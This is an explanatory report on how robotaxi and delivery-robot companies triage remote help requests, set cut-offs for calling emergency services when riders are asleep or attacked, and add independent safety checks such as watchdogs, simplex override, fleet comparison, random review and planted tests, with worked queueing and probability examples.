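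Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, blamed "a rare hardware failure" during the crossing. He said the company's robots crossed those tracks several times a day and that "human safety pilots" monitor them in real time. In the quoted statements, he did not say whether the robot had sent a help request or what the pilots did while it stood there. If the monitoring worked, someone at Coco could have known within seconds that a robot had stopped on a railway, but if the failure had cut the robot's power or connection, they might have seen only that it had gone offline.

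An operator probably could not have driven the robot away, but could have sent someone to lift it off the tracks or telephoned the railway, whose number is on a blue sign at US crossings. A call helps only if the railway can reach the train's driver while the train still has room to stop, so the operator would have had to act well before the train arrived.

Patronis (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to the NTSB that there were no reported injuries but that he could imagine a far more severe collision. He asked whether the agency was investigating and what it recommended for autonomous vehicles at crossings. Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) describes a very similar collision in Fort Lauderdale on a Friday, whereas the Miami collision happened on a Thursday. This may be a second collision or an inaccurate report of the first.

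San Diego's transit agency protested against Waymo's expansion, warning that stalled Waymos could block trolley tracks and giving the San Francisco power cut as an example. Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, replied for the state utilities commission's staff that safe driving on public roads is a matter for the DMV. The staff approved the expansion six weeks after the July 4 gridlock, but nobody could cite it in a protest because the final protest period had closed on May 28.

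### How a correct score goes out of date

A score that the triage layer doesn't update can go out of date slowly or suddenly. A battery drains steadily, fog or snow may build up over an hour, and an approaching train can turn a harmless stop on the tracks into a collision within seconds.

Urgency also depends on how long help takes to arrive. In an invented example, a robotaxi stuck in a jam has 6 kilowatt-hours of charge left at 8 p.m. Its computers, sensors and air conditioning use 2 kilowatts, so it will stop working at 11 p.m. As the traffic thickens, a tow truck takes longer to reach it.

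| Time | Charge will last | Tow truck needs | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 p.m. | 180 minutes | 30 minutes | 150 minutes |
| 9:00 p.m. | 120 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 9:30 p.m. | 90 minutes | 90 minutes | 0 |
| 10:00 p.m. | 60 minutes | 120 minutes | None; an hour too late |

A routine score is right at 8 p.m. At 10 p.m. no truck can reach the car in time, even though it still has an hour of charge and nothing seems wrong with it. The assumed delays are plausible for July 4. A passenger told KQED that her bus had moved less than a block in 45 minutes that night.

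A remote operator can't recharge a car, but early in the evening the company could have sent cars with low batteries home or had them wait away from traffic. These options disappear as the jam builds, so the request becomes more urgent while a person can do less about it.

### How long a routine request waits

The longer a request waits, the further its score can drift. Queueing theory gives the average wait for a simple model in which one operator handles urgent and routine requests that arrive at random. In this model, the operator takes urgent requests first but never interrupts a request already in progress.

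W₁ = R / (1 − ρ₁)

W₂ = R / [(1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)]

- W₁ and W₂ are the average waits of urgent and routine requests before the operator starts on them.
- ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the urgent and routine loads, meaning the share of the operator's time that each kind takes up. A load is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the average minutes each one takes.
- R is the average time a new request waits for the operator to finish the case in progress, counting zero if the operator is free.

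The loads must add up to less than 1, or the queue grows without limit.

An urgent request waits for the case in progress and for the urgent requests already in the queue, which take ρ₁W₁ minutes on average. So W₁ = R + ρ₁W₁, which rearranges to the formula for W₁. A routine request waits for the case in progress, for everything already in the queue, and for every urgent request that arrives while it waits, which adds ρ₁W₂ minutes on average. So W₂ = R + ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ + ρ₁W₂, and solving for W₂ gives its formula.

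Suppose case lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, so many cases are short and a few are long. A case in progress then has another minute to run on average, however long it has already lasted. The chance that the operator is busy equals the total load, so R is one minute times the total load.

With an urgent load of 0.5 and a routine load of 0.3, R is 0.8. Urgent requests wait 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 minutes, and routine ones wait 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.2) = 8 minutes. If the urgent load rises to 0.65, R is 0.95 and the urgent wait rises only to about 2.7 minutes, so a company that tracked only its urgent requests would see little sign that the routine wait had risen to about 54 minutes.

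Suppose a routine request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning dangerous in each minute it waits. A routine load of 0.3 means 18 such requests an hour. One of them turns dangerous in the queue about every seven hours if the average wait is 8 minutes, and nearly every hour if it is 54 minutes. Each of those requests still has a routine score.

Real control rooms have many operators, which shortens the waits at a given load. But the formulas are based on a steady flow of unrelated requests, so they understate the waits when requests arrive in bunches, as in a traffic jam or a power cut.

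### Priority that rises with waiting time

The obvious remedy is to raise a request's priority as it waits, which engineers call ageing. The computer scientist Leonard Kleinrock analysed a simple version in 1964. A request's priority is its waiting time multiplied by a rate, which is higher for urgent requests (b₁) than for routine ones (b₂). The operator always takes the request with the highest current priority, so a routine request that has waited long enough goes ahead of a new urgent one.

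If F = R / (1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂) is the average wait when the operator simply takes requests in order of arrival, the waits under Kleinrock's rule are

W₂ = F / [1 − ρ₁(1 − b₂/b₁)]

W₁ = F − ρ₂W₂(1 − b₂/b₁)

The table applies these formulas to the example. All waits are in minutes.

| Rule | Urgent load 0.5: urgent wait | Urgent load 0.5: routine wait | Urgent load 0.65: urgent wait | Urgent load 0.65: routine wait |
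|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent always first | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 54.3 |
| Routine requests age at a tenth of the urgent rate | 2.0 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 45.8 |
| Routine requests age at half the urgent rate | 3.2 | 5.3 | 14.8 | 28.1 |
| Order of arrival | 4.0 | 4.0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

At the lighter load, gentle ageing adds less than half a minute to the wait for urgent requests. At the heavier load, the same setting more than doubles their wait, from 2.7 to 6.6 minutes, and routine requests still wait three quarters of an hour. Faster ageing cuts the routine wait to 28 minutes but raises the urgent wait to almost 15 minutes, which could be disastrous if an urgent request concerns a person under a car.

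No setting avoids this trade-off, because ρ₁W₁ + ρ₂W₂ comes to the same total in every row for a given load (3.2 at the lighter load and about 18 at the heavier one). Ageing can move waiting time from routine requests to urgent ones, but it can't reduce that total.

Averages also hide the longest waits. In 2014 the mathematicians David Stanford, Peter Taylor and Ilze Ziedins worked out the full distribution of waiting times for this kind of queue, which they call an accumulating priority queue. A hospital or robot company could use such results to choose rates that keep, say, 90% of each class within a target wait, if it has enough staff to make that possible.

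Ageing works best when danger grows roughly in step with waiting time, as it might for a rider in a hot car, and fails when danger rises suddenly. Suppose a question about a dirty cabin and a request from a robot stopped on a railway crossing both start with 10 points and gain one point a minute. After 15 minutes, both have 25 points and still rank below a new collision report, which starts with 50. If the crossing's lights begin to flash half a minute before a train arrives, ageing adds only half a point to the robot's request in that time.

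If requests gained three points a minute, the robot's request and the question about the dirty cabin would both have 55 points after 15 minutes and would overtake a new collision report. Both have waited equally long, so ageing can't rank one above the other, whatever the rate.

### Hard time limits

A company can also set a maximum wait, after which a request moves to the front of the queue. This guards against requests that nobody ever opens, but like ageing, it only changes the order. With the heavier load, the average wait across both classes, weighted by load, is 19 minutes in any order that ignores how long cases will take. A 10-minute limit for everyone would therefore be missed constantly. Most of the queue would soon be past the limit, and operators would be taking requests roughly in order of arrival.

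A limit works much better if it triggers a response that adds capacity or reduces the number of requests, rather than just changing a request's place in the queue. The operator could call in more staff, send a crew or stop taking new riders in the area.

The limit also has to depend on where the vehicle has stopped, because a car parked at the kerb can safely wait an hour, while one on a railway should not wait at all. If Dapelo's estimate is right, a 10-minute limit would have flagged the Miami robot about five minutes before the train arrived, which might have been too late to get anyone there. A two-minute limit would have left 13 minutes. But applying a two-minute limit to every stopped robotaxi would have triggered 1,593 alerts in the area of December's power cut.

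### Scoring the request again

Ageing and time limits both rely on how long a request has waited instead of information about what has changed. The triage layer could instead recalculate each score from fresh data, as Fleet-DAgger does for every simulated robot at every step. Much of this data, such as a robot's position, speed and battery level, takes up only a few bytes. With that data and a map of railway lines, the triage layer could have given the Miami robot the highest score as soon as it stopped, even without detecting a train.

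The score should reflect how much time is left to help as well as the present danger. The robotaxi with the draining battery would then move up the queue at about 9 p.m., while a truck could still reach it. The calculation also needs information from outside the car, such as how fast traffic is moving nearby and when the next train is due.

A car's score can't be updated with new information while the car is offline, so it stays the same unless the triage layer raises it because contact was lost. Raising the score makes sense for one robot on a railway crossing. But when a crowd overloads the phone network, dozens of cars may lose contact together, and their scores would all rise by the same amount.

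New traffic data would also raise the scores of all the cars in a stuck line at the same time, even if only the first car needs an answer. Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, told KQED that if the first car can't work out how to proceed, the rest get stuck too.

Rescoring can't expose a silent failure if the new data comes only from the robot's own software. If scores change every few seconds, two requests can also swap places repeatedly while an operator tries to choose between them. A company could prevent this by moving a request only when its score changes by more than a set margin, but the queue would then respond more slowly to gradual changes.

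Even accurate rescoring lengthens the queue for urgent help. Suppose that, at the heavier load, it moves a third of the routine work into the urgent class, raising the urgent load to 0.75 and lowering the routine load to 0.2. The average urgent wait rises from 2.7 to 3.8 minutes, but the requests that were moved are much better off, since they would otherwise have waited 54 minutes. Requests left in the routine class, including any whose danger did not show in the new data, now wait 76 minutes on average.

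## Sleeping riders, attacked riders and the cost of a wrong rating

Updating a score is useful only if someone has decided how much danger justifies a response. That decision is especially hard when the rider is in danger but the car is driving correctly, because the car's software has no driving problem to report. Waymo's support staff talk to passengers and may be a separate team from the operators who answer the cars' questions. They have drawn complaints both for calling 911 when riders had only fallen asleep and for refusing to move cars while people outside were attacking them.

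### Riders who did not wake up

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door. A Waymo assistant had repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers before calling 911, according to *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*, a July 2026 Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics.

If a rider doesn't get out at the end of a trip, staff usually talk to them through the speakers and look through the cabin cameras. If the rider still doesn't respond, company rules often require a 911 call. A taxi driver can wake most sleeping riders in seconds by shouting or shaking their shoulder, but a robotaxi has no driver, so firefighters have to wake them.

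Kasendar's trip had ended nearly an hour before the firefighters woke him. It isn't public how much of that hour passed before staff first tried to reach him. If his heart had stopped, help would have come far too late, so a company that calls 911 too readily can still be too slow in a real emergency.

Emergency crews in Austin call these cases "sleepers". Roger Patterson, a commander with the local ambulance service, counted 99 in Waymo's first nine months in the city, or about one every three days. About 3% of such calls end with a hospital trip. If that share refers to the 99 calls, about three people went to hospital, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to almost 9%.

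Austin's dispatchers treat a call as a possible heart attack if the assistant can't tell whether the rider is breathing. Patterson told city council members in April 2026 that the calls were "very resource-heavy" and tied up crews that other people might need. His quoted remarks don't include a dollar figure or a number of crew hours.

San Francisco's officials gave Bloomberg no figures, but Austin's said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025. San Francisco's fire department averages 507 calls a day, according to SFMTA, so even if its crews went to all 250, these would make up only about one call in 740. The average burden is small, but riders probably fall asleep most often late on weekend nights, when crews are already busy. The complaint also predates Waymo's growth. Digital Trends' *Robotaxis have a passenger problem that no one thought of* describes a letter in which San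 Francisco agencies objected to three such calls by Cruise's staff within a couple of months.

### The arguments for and against calling

Waymo's product director David Margines argues that its cars can be safer than a taxi in an emergency, because a taxi driver may not know what to do. A birth in San Francisco in December 2025 gives his argument some support, although a taxi driver would also have noticed that the passenger needed help. She was on her way to hospital when she went into the last stage of labour in the back seat. The car detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant checked on her and rightly called 911.

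The better argument for Waymo is that its staff can't touch the rider, and on camera a drunk person asleep may look the same as someone who has overdosed. A wrong guess could leave someone to die in the car. Kasendar had no complaint, and said the response made him more likely to use Waymo again.

Emergency services mostly object to who does the work. Smith, the legal scholar, told Bloomberg that local governments are "massively subsidizing" driverless cars, and that companies have less reason to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of Chandler, a Phoenix suburb, wants one standard procedure for opening the doors, immobilising the car and contacting the company's staff. A crew with a four-minute response time can't look up each company's method on the way.

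*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo told CNN it had cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than 50%. The percentage alone doesn't show whether staff have become better at waking people, which would be good news, or simply less willing to call, in which case some of the calls they no longer make may have been for riders who needed help.

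### Where to set the cut-off

As with runtime monitors, real emergencies are rare enough that most alarms are false. But a call that is probably unnecessary can still be the right decision if a missed emergency is bad enough. Let p be the chance that the rider is in real danger. Staff who don't call risk an average cost of p × C(miss), where C(miss) is the harm that a call would have prevented. Staff who do call risk (1 − p) × C(false), where C(false) is the cost of an unnecessary call. They should therefore call when

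p × C(miss) > (1 − p) × C(false)

Solving for p gives the cut-off:

p > C(false) / [C(false) + C(miss)]

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off for calling is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. Suppose a rider has a 3% chance of being ill, as in Austin. The expected loss is 0.03 × 99 = 2.97 from not calling and 0.97 × 1 = 0.97 from calling, so staff should call even though 97 out of 100 such calls will be false alarms.

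Austin's 3% would justify a call if a miss is at least about 32 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably accept that ratio if a miss means a death and a false alarm means annoying a fire crew. But going to hospital is a rough measure of danger. Some of the riders who went may have needed only observation, and a few of those who didn't may have been at risk of choking if nobody had woken them.

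### When the ambulance service bears the cost

The 1% cut-off is based on counting a false alarm as only one unit of harm. That may be about right for a company, which loses some staff time and the use of a car. But the city also has to send a crew, and the harm is much greater if that crew is needed elsewhere.

In this invented example, the crew's time adds one more unit. On a busy night, the call also has a 1 in 10 chance of delaying help for another patient, which would cause as much harm as a missed emergency (99 units). That adds 0.1 × 99 = 9.9 units.

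| Costs counted | False alarm | Miss | Call if the chance of an emergency is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| The company's and a free crew's | 2 | 99 | 2% |
| The company's, the crew's and another patient's | 11.9 | 99 | 11% |

If a rider has a 3% chance of being ill, calling is the better choice under the first two rows but not under the last. Waymo's staff and Austin's ambulance service could therefore agree on every fact about a sleeping rider and still disagree about whether to call.

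Emergency services are sometimes busy at night. At 1:58 a.m. on Sunday, March 1, 2026, Austin received the first 911 call about a shooting that injured 15 people and killed four, including the gunman, The Austin Chronicle reported. Nobody has reported a call about a sleeping rider during the response, but 2 a.m. on a Sunday is a likely time for one.

A city could charge companies for unnecessary calls, as many already do for false burglar alarms. A charge equal to the public cost would in theory move the company's cut-off for calling to where the city wants it. An excessive charge would be dangerous, because staff might hesitate to call for help for a rider who was ill.

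Better information about the rider would help both sides more than arguing over the cut-off. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 unresponsive riders are ill. Staff with a clear view of the cabin can see that 800 are breathing normally, and only four of these (0.5%) are ill. The other 26 ill riders are among the remaining 200 (13%). The company and the busy ambulance service would then agree to call only for the 200, which cuts calls by 80% but leaves four ill riders without an ambulance. Staff could reduce that risk by continuing to watch the 800, since a drunk rider who is breathing normally now may not be in 20 minutes. The company could also send its own employee to knock on the window.

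### Toy guns in San Mateo

A false alarm can also endanger the person in the car. On July 6, 2026, two teenagers were drinking and firing soft water-filled pellets from a moving Waymo in San Mateo, California. The cabin cameras picked up what looked like a real firearm. Waymo's staff called 911 and stopped the car in a parking lot, where officers met it with drawn guns and a police dog, according to The Next Web (2026).

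Police spokesperson Jeanine Luna told NPR that officers had received a call about a "firearm" fired from a moving vehicle with possibly intoxicated occupants, as Michigan Public (2026) reports. She called the stop "wholly appropriate", and it probably was, given what the police had been told. Waymo also had good reason to call, since people were shooting something out of one of its cars.

The error was in how serious the report sounded by the time officers acted on it. Something similar happens with sleeping riders in Austin, where "can't tell whether he is breathing" becomes a possible heart attack. Dispatchers have to prepare for the worst, so an uncertain description usually raises the urgency. Telling officers the gun was "possibly a toy" might have led to a calmer stop, but it would have put them at risk if the gun had been real.

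### Riders trapped during an attack

In January 2026 a man punched the windows of Doug Fulop's Waymo in San Francisco, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill the three people inside. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that the riders called 911 and Waymo. Waymo's staff said they would not direct the car away with someone standing nearby, and that the riders would be fine with the doors locked. The attack lasted about six minutes, until cheering bystanders distracted the man and he moved far enough away for the car to leave. Police arrived shortly afterwards, and their report supports Fulop's account.

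On May 9, two men stopped Sherman Watson's Waymo in San Francisco's Marina District. One of them grabbed the bumper, and the car did not move while they smashed its windows and climbed on it. Remote support declined Watson's request to move the car, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that Watson was in the front passenger seat as the windshield shattered and had no way to sound the horn. He was trapped for about ten minutes and later reported a possible cut from the glass. Waymo also refused to give him the car's video.

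Earlier cases were shorter or less violent.

| Date and place | What people outside did | What staff did | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, San Francisco | Two men stood in front of Amina Green's car | Spoke to her, having seen the men on camera | A few minutes |
| 2024, San Francisco | A man tried to cover the sensors of a couple's car | Spoke to the couple | Minutes |
| May 2025, Los Angeles | Five men on e-bikes surrounded a car and banged on its windows | Not reported | About five minutes |
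| January 2026, San Francisco | A man attacked Fulop's car | Stayed on the phone; refused to move the car | About six minutes |
| May 2026, San Francisco | Two men smashed Watson's car | Refused to move the car | About ten minutes |

Green told KQED that while she waited, the car's screen showed a message that help would come shortly. Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves* adds that she called support herself. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes another case, in which a man waved a knife beside a car at a traffic light and then walked off. No account describes remote staff ending an attack.

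The cars behaved as Waymo designed them to. Their software stops when it detects a person in the way, whatever that person intends, and stopping is nearly always right. Most of these riders raised the alarm themselves, so the requests reached someone. Waymo's ratings of those requests are not public. Staff who told Fulop's group that it would be fine may have underrated the danger, or they may have understood it and had nothing else to offer.

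On its help page in 2024, Waymo told threatened riders to call 911 and warned that the car might stay where it was until police arrived. It also told the couple in the second case that riders should remain inside during an attack, according to ABC7 News' *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*. Staying inside is sensible while the windows hold, but police took six minutes to reach Fulop, and the windows may break before help arrives.

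### Whether staff should move the car

Calling 911 has a low cut-off because an unnecessary call rarely hurts anyone badly. Moving the car has a higher one because the car could run over the person in front of it. Here a miss means leaving the car in place when the rider is then badly hurt, and a false alarm means injuring someone outside when the rider would have been safe. If both are equally bad, the formula gives a cut-off of 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. Staff could therefore be right to call 911 when a sleeping rider faces a 3% risk and to keep the car still when an attacked rider faces a 30% risk.

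The 50% figure holds only if moving the car always injures somebody. If a slow retreat injures someone only once in ten attempts, the expected harm from a false alarm falls to a tenth and the cut-off drops to about 9%. Backing away at walking pace on an empty street might well be that safe. Sounding the horn carries almost no risk, so staff or riders should be able to do it on slight suspicion.

None of the six publicised attacks seriously injured a rider, which suggests that the risk of serious injury in an attack is below 50%. But six cases are far too few to show that it is below 9%.

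The Autopian's *Waymo incident that trapped harassed passengers in car is a reminder* points out that moving a car against attackers requires a judgment about whose safety comes first. It is unclear how the legal standards for human self-defence would apply to a machine. Staff would also have to rely partly on the rider's account, and a frightened or impatient rider might describe a protester or a confused pedestrian as an attacker. These are good reasons for caution, but they are weaker when the company's cameras show a man smashing the windshield.

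Waymo called the attack on Fulop a "rare occurrence", which is surely true given its 15 million trips in 2025. That rarity matters to anyone deciding whether to take a robotaxi, but it doesn't affect the cut-off, because p is the chance of serious harm once a man is already punching the windows.

Some riders prefer a car that stays still. Anders Sorman-Nilsson, the passenger in the e-bike case, thought a human driver might have panicked or made him hand over his wallet. Green still felt safer in a Waymo than with some ride-hailing drivers. But Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy of not intervening.

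## Checks that depend on neither the robot nor the ranking

Cameras on Austin's school buses revealed that robotaxis were passing the buses illegally, and a wheel-speed check stopped the Cruise car after its tracker had lost the pedestrian. Nobody had installed either one to catch a robotaxi's errors of judgment. They worked as independent checks because they relied on different evidence from the software that had failed and would go wrong for different reasons. A company can also build such checks on purpose.

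### What makes a check independent

Nuro, which develops self-driving software, wrote in its letter to Senator Markey that it has "multiple independent layers of protection". The number of layers matters less than whether they fail for the same reason. Two programs that read the same camera can both fail to raise an alert because its lens is dirty.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because of something they share. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can cancel the benefit of having a backup. They credit the nuclear industry with leading work on these failures, starting with a US reactor safety study in 1975.

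Suppose two checks each miss 10% of dangers. If they are independent, they both miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. Now suppose a shared cause, such as glare in a camera that both use, defeats both checks in 5% of dangers. Each check still misses 10% in total, so in the remaining 95% of dangers it misses a share q, where

0.05 + 0.95 × q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.053

P(both miss) = 0.05 + 0.95 × q² ≈ 0.053

The pair now misses about 5.3% of dangers, more than five times as many as before. Testing each check separately would not reveal this, because each one still misses 10%.

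| Number of checks | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a 5% shared cause | Missed by all, with a 1% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% |

If a shared cause makes every check fail together 5% of the time, adding a third check hardly helps, and even a hundred checks could not bring the chance that all of them miss a failure below 5%. Moving one of the first two checks to a different camera would probably help much more.

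Engineers often measure the overlap with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. It is 0.5 in the 5% example. Nuclear engineers look for shared causes by comparing the components' design, hardware, installation, maintenance and surroundings. For robots, engineers should also compare training data and software updates.

A company can also test directly whether two checks tend to miss the same dangers. If each check missed 100 of 1,000 known dangers and their failures were independent, about 10 dangers should have escaped both. If 53 did, the failures almost certainly share a cause. However, the company has to learn of those 1,000 dangers from some other source, or the count will leave out the ones that both checks missed.

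### A physical sensor of another kind

A contact sensor, like the landing switches that Amazon left off its MK30 drone, can catch errors in cameras and lidar. A robotaxi could have one underneath. Koopman notes that the Cruise car's body hid the pedestrian from its lidars, which contributed to the wrong diagnosis before and after the impact. A pressure-sensitive strip under the car would have responded to her regardless of the tracker's output.

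Such a sensor catches silent failures in which the software is wrong about a physical fact, such as whether the robot is on the ground or has something in its grip. It adds weight, wiring and maintenance to every robot, and a strip under a car would also react to branches and kerbs. A pressure sensor cannot catch errors about what something means, such as whether a sign closes a lane.

The robot's software also has to act when sensor readings conflict. The Cruise car's traction control reacted to something resisting its movement, but the car kept moving for another five seconds.

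### A simple program that can stop a complex one

A learned policy is too complicated to test in every situation, so a company can let it drive but give a much smaller program the power to override it. The small program compares a few measurements with fixed limits, such as the distance the robot needs to stop. If the robot breaks a limit, the program brakes or switches to a simpler controller. Engineers call this a simplex architecture. They can test the small program far more thoroughly than a neural network because it has few rules.

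The Cruise crash is a partial example. According to Koopman, the car had largely lost track of the pedestrian and braked because its sensors detected something in the road ahead, which it treated as a possible person. It braked far too late to prevent the impact. Still, detecting that a space is occupied is easier than identifying what occupies it, so a check for occupancy can work when recognition fails.

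The safety program needs to get sensor data independently of the tracker. If it receives only the tracker's list of objects, it can't detect a person missing from that list.

The program also catches only dangers that its rules describe. A freeway lane that a road crew has just closed may be empty, so a rule about obstacles would let the car in. Stopping is the wrong response on a railway crossing or in mid-air, so the program needs a different safe action for each place.

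The main drawback is unnecessary stops. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week, according to its letter. One false stop every 10,000 miles would mean 400 a week, and many of those would trigger a help request or block a lane. Slowing down first would avoid some of these stops.

### A watchdog for silence and lack of progress

A watchdog is a timer that raises an alarm unless something keeps resetting it. A robot might reset it by sending a short message every second, and the company's computers would alert an operator when several messages in a row failed to arrive. A triage layer that only waits for requests would treat the same silence as normal.

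Several companies have a watchdog on the vehicle. Motional wrote that its cars come to a controlled stop if they lose the connection during a support session, and Nuro's cars go to a safe state if they lose it completely. A robot that has lost power can't do either, so the company also needs a timer at its own end. ISO 7856, the standard for remote support of low-speed automated vehicles, has a communication requirement that covers vehicles on standby, when nobody is helping them.

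A longer time limit reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Suppose 3,000 robots each send a message every second and the network loses 1% of messages at random. An alarm after three missing messages in a row would go off falsely about 260 times a day. Waiting for five would cut that to about once every 39 days and add only two seconds' delay. Real networks are worse than this, because a tunnel or an overloaded phone mast can block hundreds of messages in a row, often from many robots at once. This is another common cause, and it produces false alarms in bunches.

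The message should include evidence of progress, such as the robot's position or its last completed step. Otherwise a small program could keep sending "all well" after the main software has frozen. The fixed rule that Jiang and colleagues tested on a walking robot, with modest results, was a watchdog of this kind. The time limits on waiting requests are also watchdogs, but they monitor the queue instead of the robot.

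A watchdog timer catches crashed software, dead batteries and stuck robots, but it misses a robot that makes steady progress in the wrong direction. It can also miss a false report of success, since a "landed" message normally switches the timer off. A safer design would keep the timer running until a separate device, such as the charger on the pad, detected the drone.

### Comparing robots across the fleet

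Fleet comparison counts an unusual event across many robots and raises an alarm when the count is far above normal. For example, nine cars braking hard at a junction in one afternoon suggest a fault in the software or a change in the road, while a single case is little evidence of either. Waymo's engineers traced the school bus fault while analysing a rise in unusual events, and after the San Francisco power cut the company added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark traffic lights.

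The comparison is more informative if a company first installs an update in only half of its cars. Suppose the fleet then passes ten stopped school buses, and cars with the update make nine of those passes. If the update made no difference and both halves drove similar routes, each pass would be equally likely to come from either half. The chance that the updated half would make nine or more of the passes would then be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. The count should come from something the update can't affect, such as the cameras on the buses.

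When a company watches many places at once, some will show clusters of events by chance. If it tracks hard braking at 10,000 junctions that average 0.2 events a day each, an alarm set at four events a day would go off by chance somewhere about every other day. Raising the threshold to five would cut that to about once every six weeks.

Fleet comparison takes little extra work because much of the data already exists, but it can't protect the first few robots. It also misses a fault that every robot has always had, because the normal count already includes it.

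### Random review and the rule of three

A company can also have people review a random sample of the requests that its triage layer rated routine. This catches misjudged urgency that never led to a crash or complaint. Suppose reviewers examine n requests and find no dangerous ones. If the true share of dangerous requests is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

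(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Rate to rule out | Reviews needed, with no dangerous case | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 500 hours |

A single dangerous case changes the limit to about 4.7 / n, so ruling out 1 in 1,000 would then take about 4,700 reviews.

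Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that nobody had during a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. For example, if only 30 of 3,000 clean reviews covered requests made in snow, the danger rate among such requests could still be as high as about 10%.

A large company could spare 50 hours of staff time. Waymo usually has 70 operators on duty, who together work that many hours in about 43 minutes. Even if a careful review takes five minutes, a large company could manage 3,000 reviews every few months.

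A more serious problem is that reviewers may watch the same misleading video as the operator and make the same mistake. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events proves little unless the methods for detecting them were thorough. If reviewers recognise only a share s of the dangerous cases, the limit becomes 3 / (n × s). With s at 0.8, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,750 reviews. If the video completely hides a kind of danger, s is zero for that kind and no number of reviews will reveal it.

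Reviewers should therefore get evidence that the operator didn't have. Footage from the following minute is easy to add and often shows how the situation turned out. Other cars' cameras, road crews' records and complaints from the public are better because they don't depend on the robot's view. Hiding the urgency score and the operator's answer would also keep reviewers from deferring to them.

#### Robots that sent no request

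Tesla's random audits cover only help request cases, so they can't find silent failures. A company could add random clips from robots that never asked for help, but it would have to review a very large number to rule out rare failures. At an assumed average of 15 mph, Waymo's four million miles a week take about 16 million minutes. A reviewer who found nothing wrong in 3,000 random minutes would have ruled out a danger rate above 1 in 1,000, but there could still be up to 16,000 dangerous minutes a week.

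Sampling works much better where danger is more likely. Austin's school district recorded about 1.5 illegal passes a week before Waymo's fix. If Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus there 500 times a week (an invented figure), the rate was 3 in 1,000. A review of clips from 1,000 such encounters would then have had about a 95% chance of including at least one illegal pass. The company should use bus routes and timetables to choose the clips, because searching for scenes the car labelled "stopped school bus" would miss every bus the car failed to recognise.

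### Planted tests

Random review is a poor way to find rare dangers because most of the sample is harmless. A planted test avoids this by putting a dangerous case with a known answer into the system. Airport security software does something similar by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags. A robot company could insert a recorded request from a car blocking an ambulance, then check what score the request gets, how long it waits and what the operator answers.

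If the triage layer rates 95 of 100 planted dangers as urgent, its true miss rate for cases like those is probably between 2% and 11%. The same cases can measure how many dangers the reviewers recognise, which gives the value of s.

Companies already use some parts of such checks. In their letters, Waymo described certifying its operators on playbacks of real events, and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, described turning mishandled sessions into training simulations. Waymo also checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions. Zoox wrote that it regularly tests its operators but did not explain how. None of the seven companies described hiding tests in the live queue, where operators would not know which request was a test.

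Live tests take operators away from real requests, though one 20-second test per operator per hour would use about 0.6% of their time. The company should withdraw a test when the queue is long, and run separate exercises to learn how the system performs under load. It also has to make sure that no operator sends a fire crew to a simulated accident.

Planted tests can catch misjudged urgency, slow answers and wrong answers. To look for silent failures, engineers can run the robot's software on recorded sensor data and check whether it asks for help. Both methods can test only for dangers people have thought of, and few would have thought to test for a pedestrian thrown under a car by another car.

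### A reporting line for outsiders

Firefighters, bus drivers and passers-by can report silent failures and correct bad urgency scores, but only if someone answers their calls. The phone line for these reports needs its own staff so that it still works when the help queue fails.

Separate staff need not cost much. During the December 2025 power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo in about five hours. At two minutes per call, these would have kept one person busy about a fifth of the time. Two people with no other duties could have answered nearly all of them immediately, though police, fire crews and the public would have added more calls.

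A hoax caller could try to use the line to interfere with a car. Staff could reduce this risk by letting any caller raise a car's urgency score but moving the car only on instructions from callers whose identity they had confirmed. The line also needs a witness, and there may be nobody watching a delivery robot at 4 a.m.

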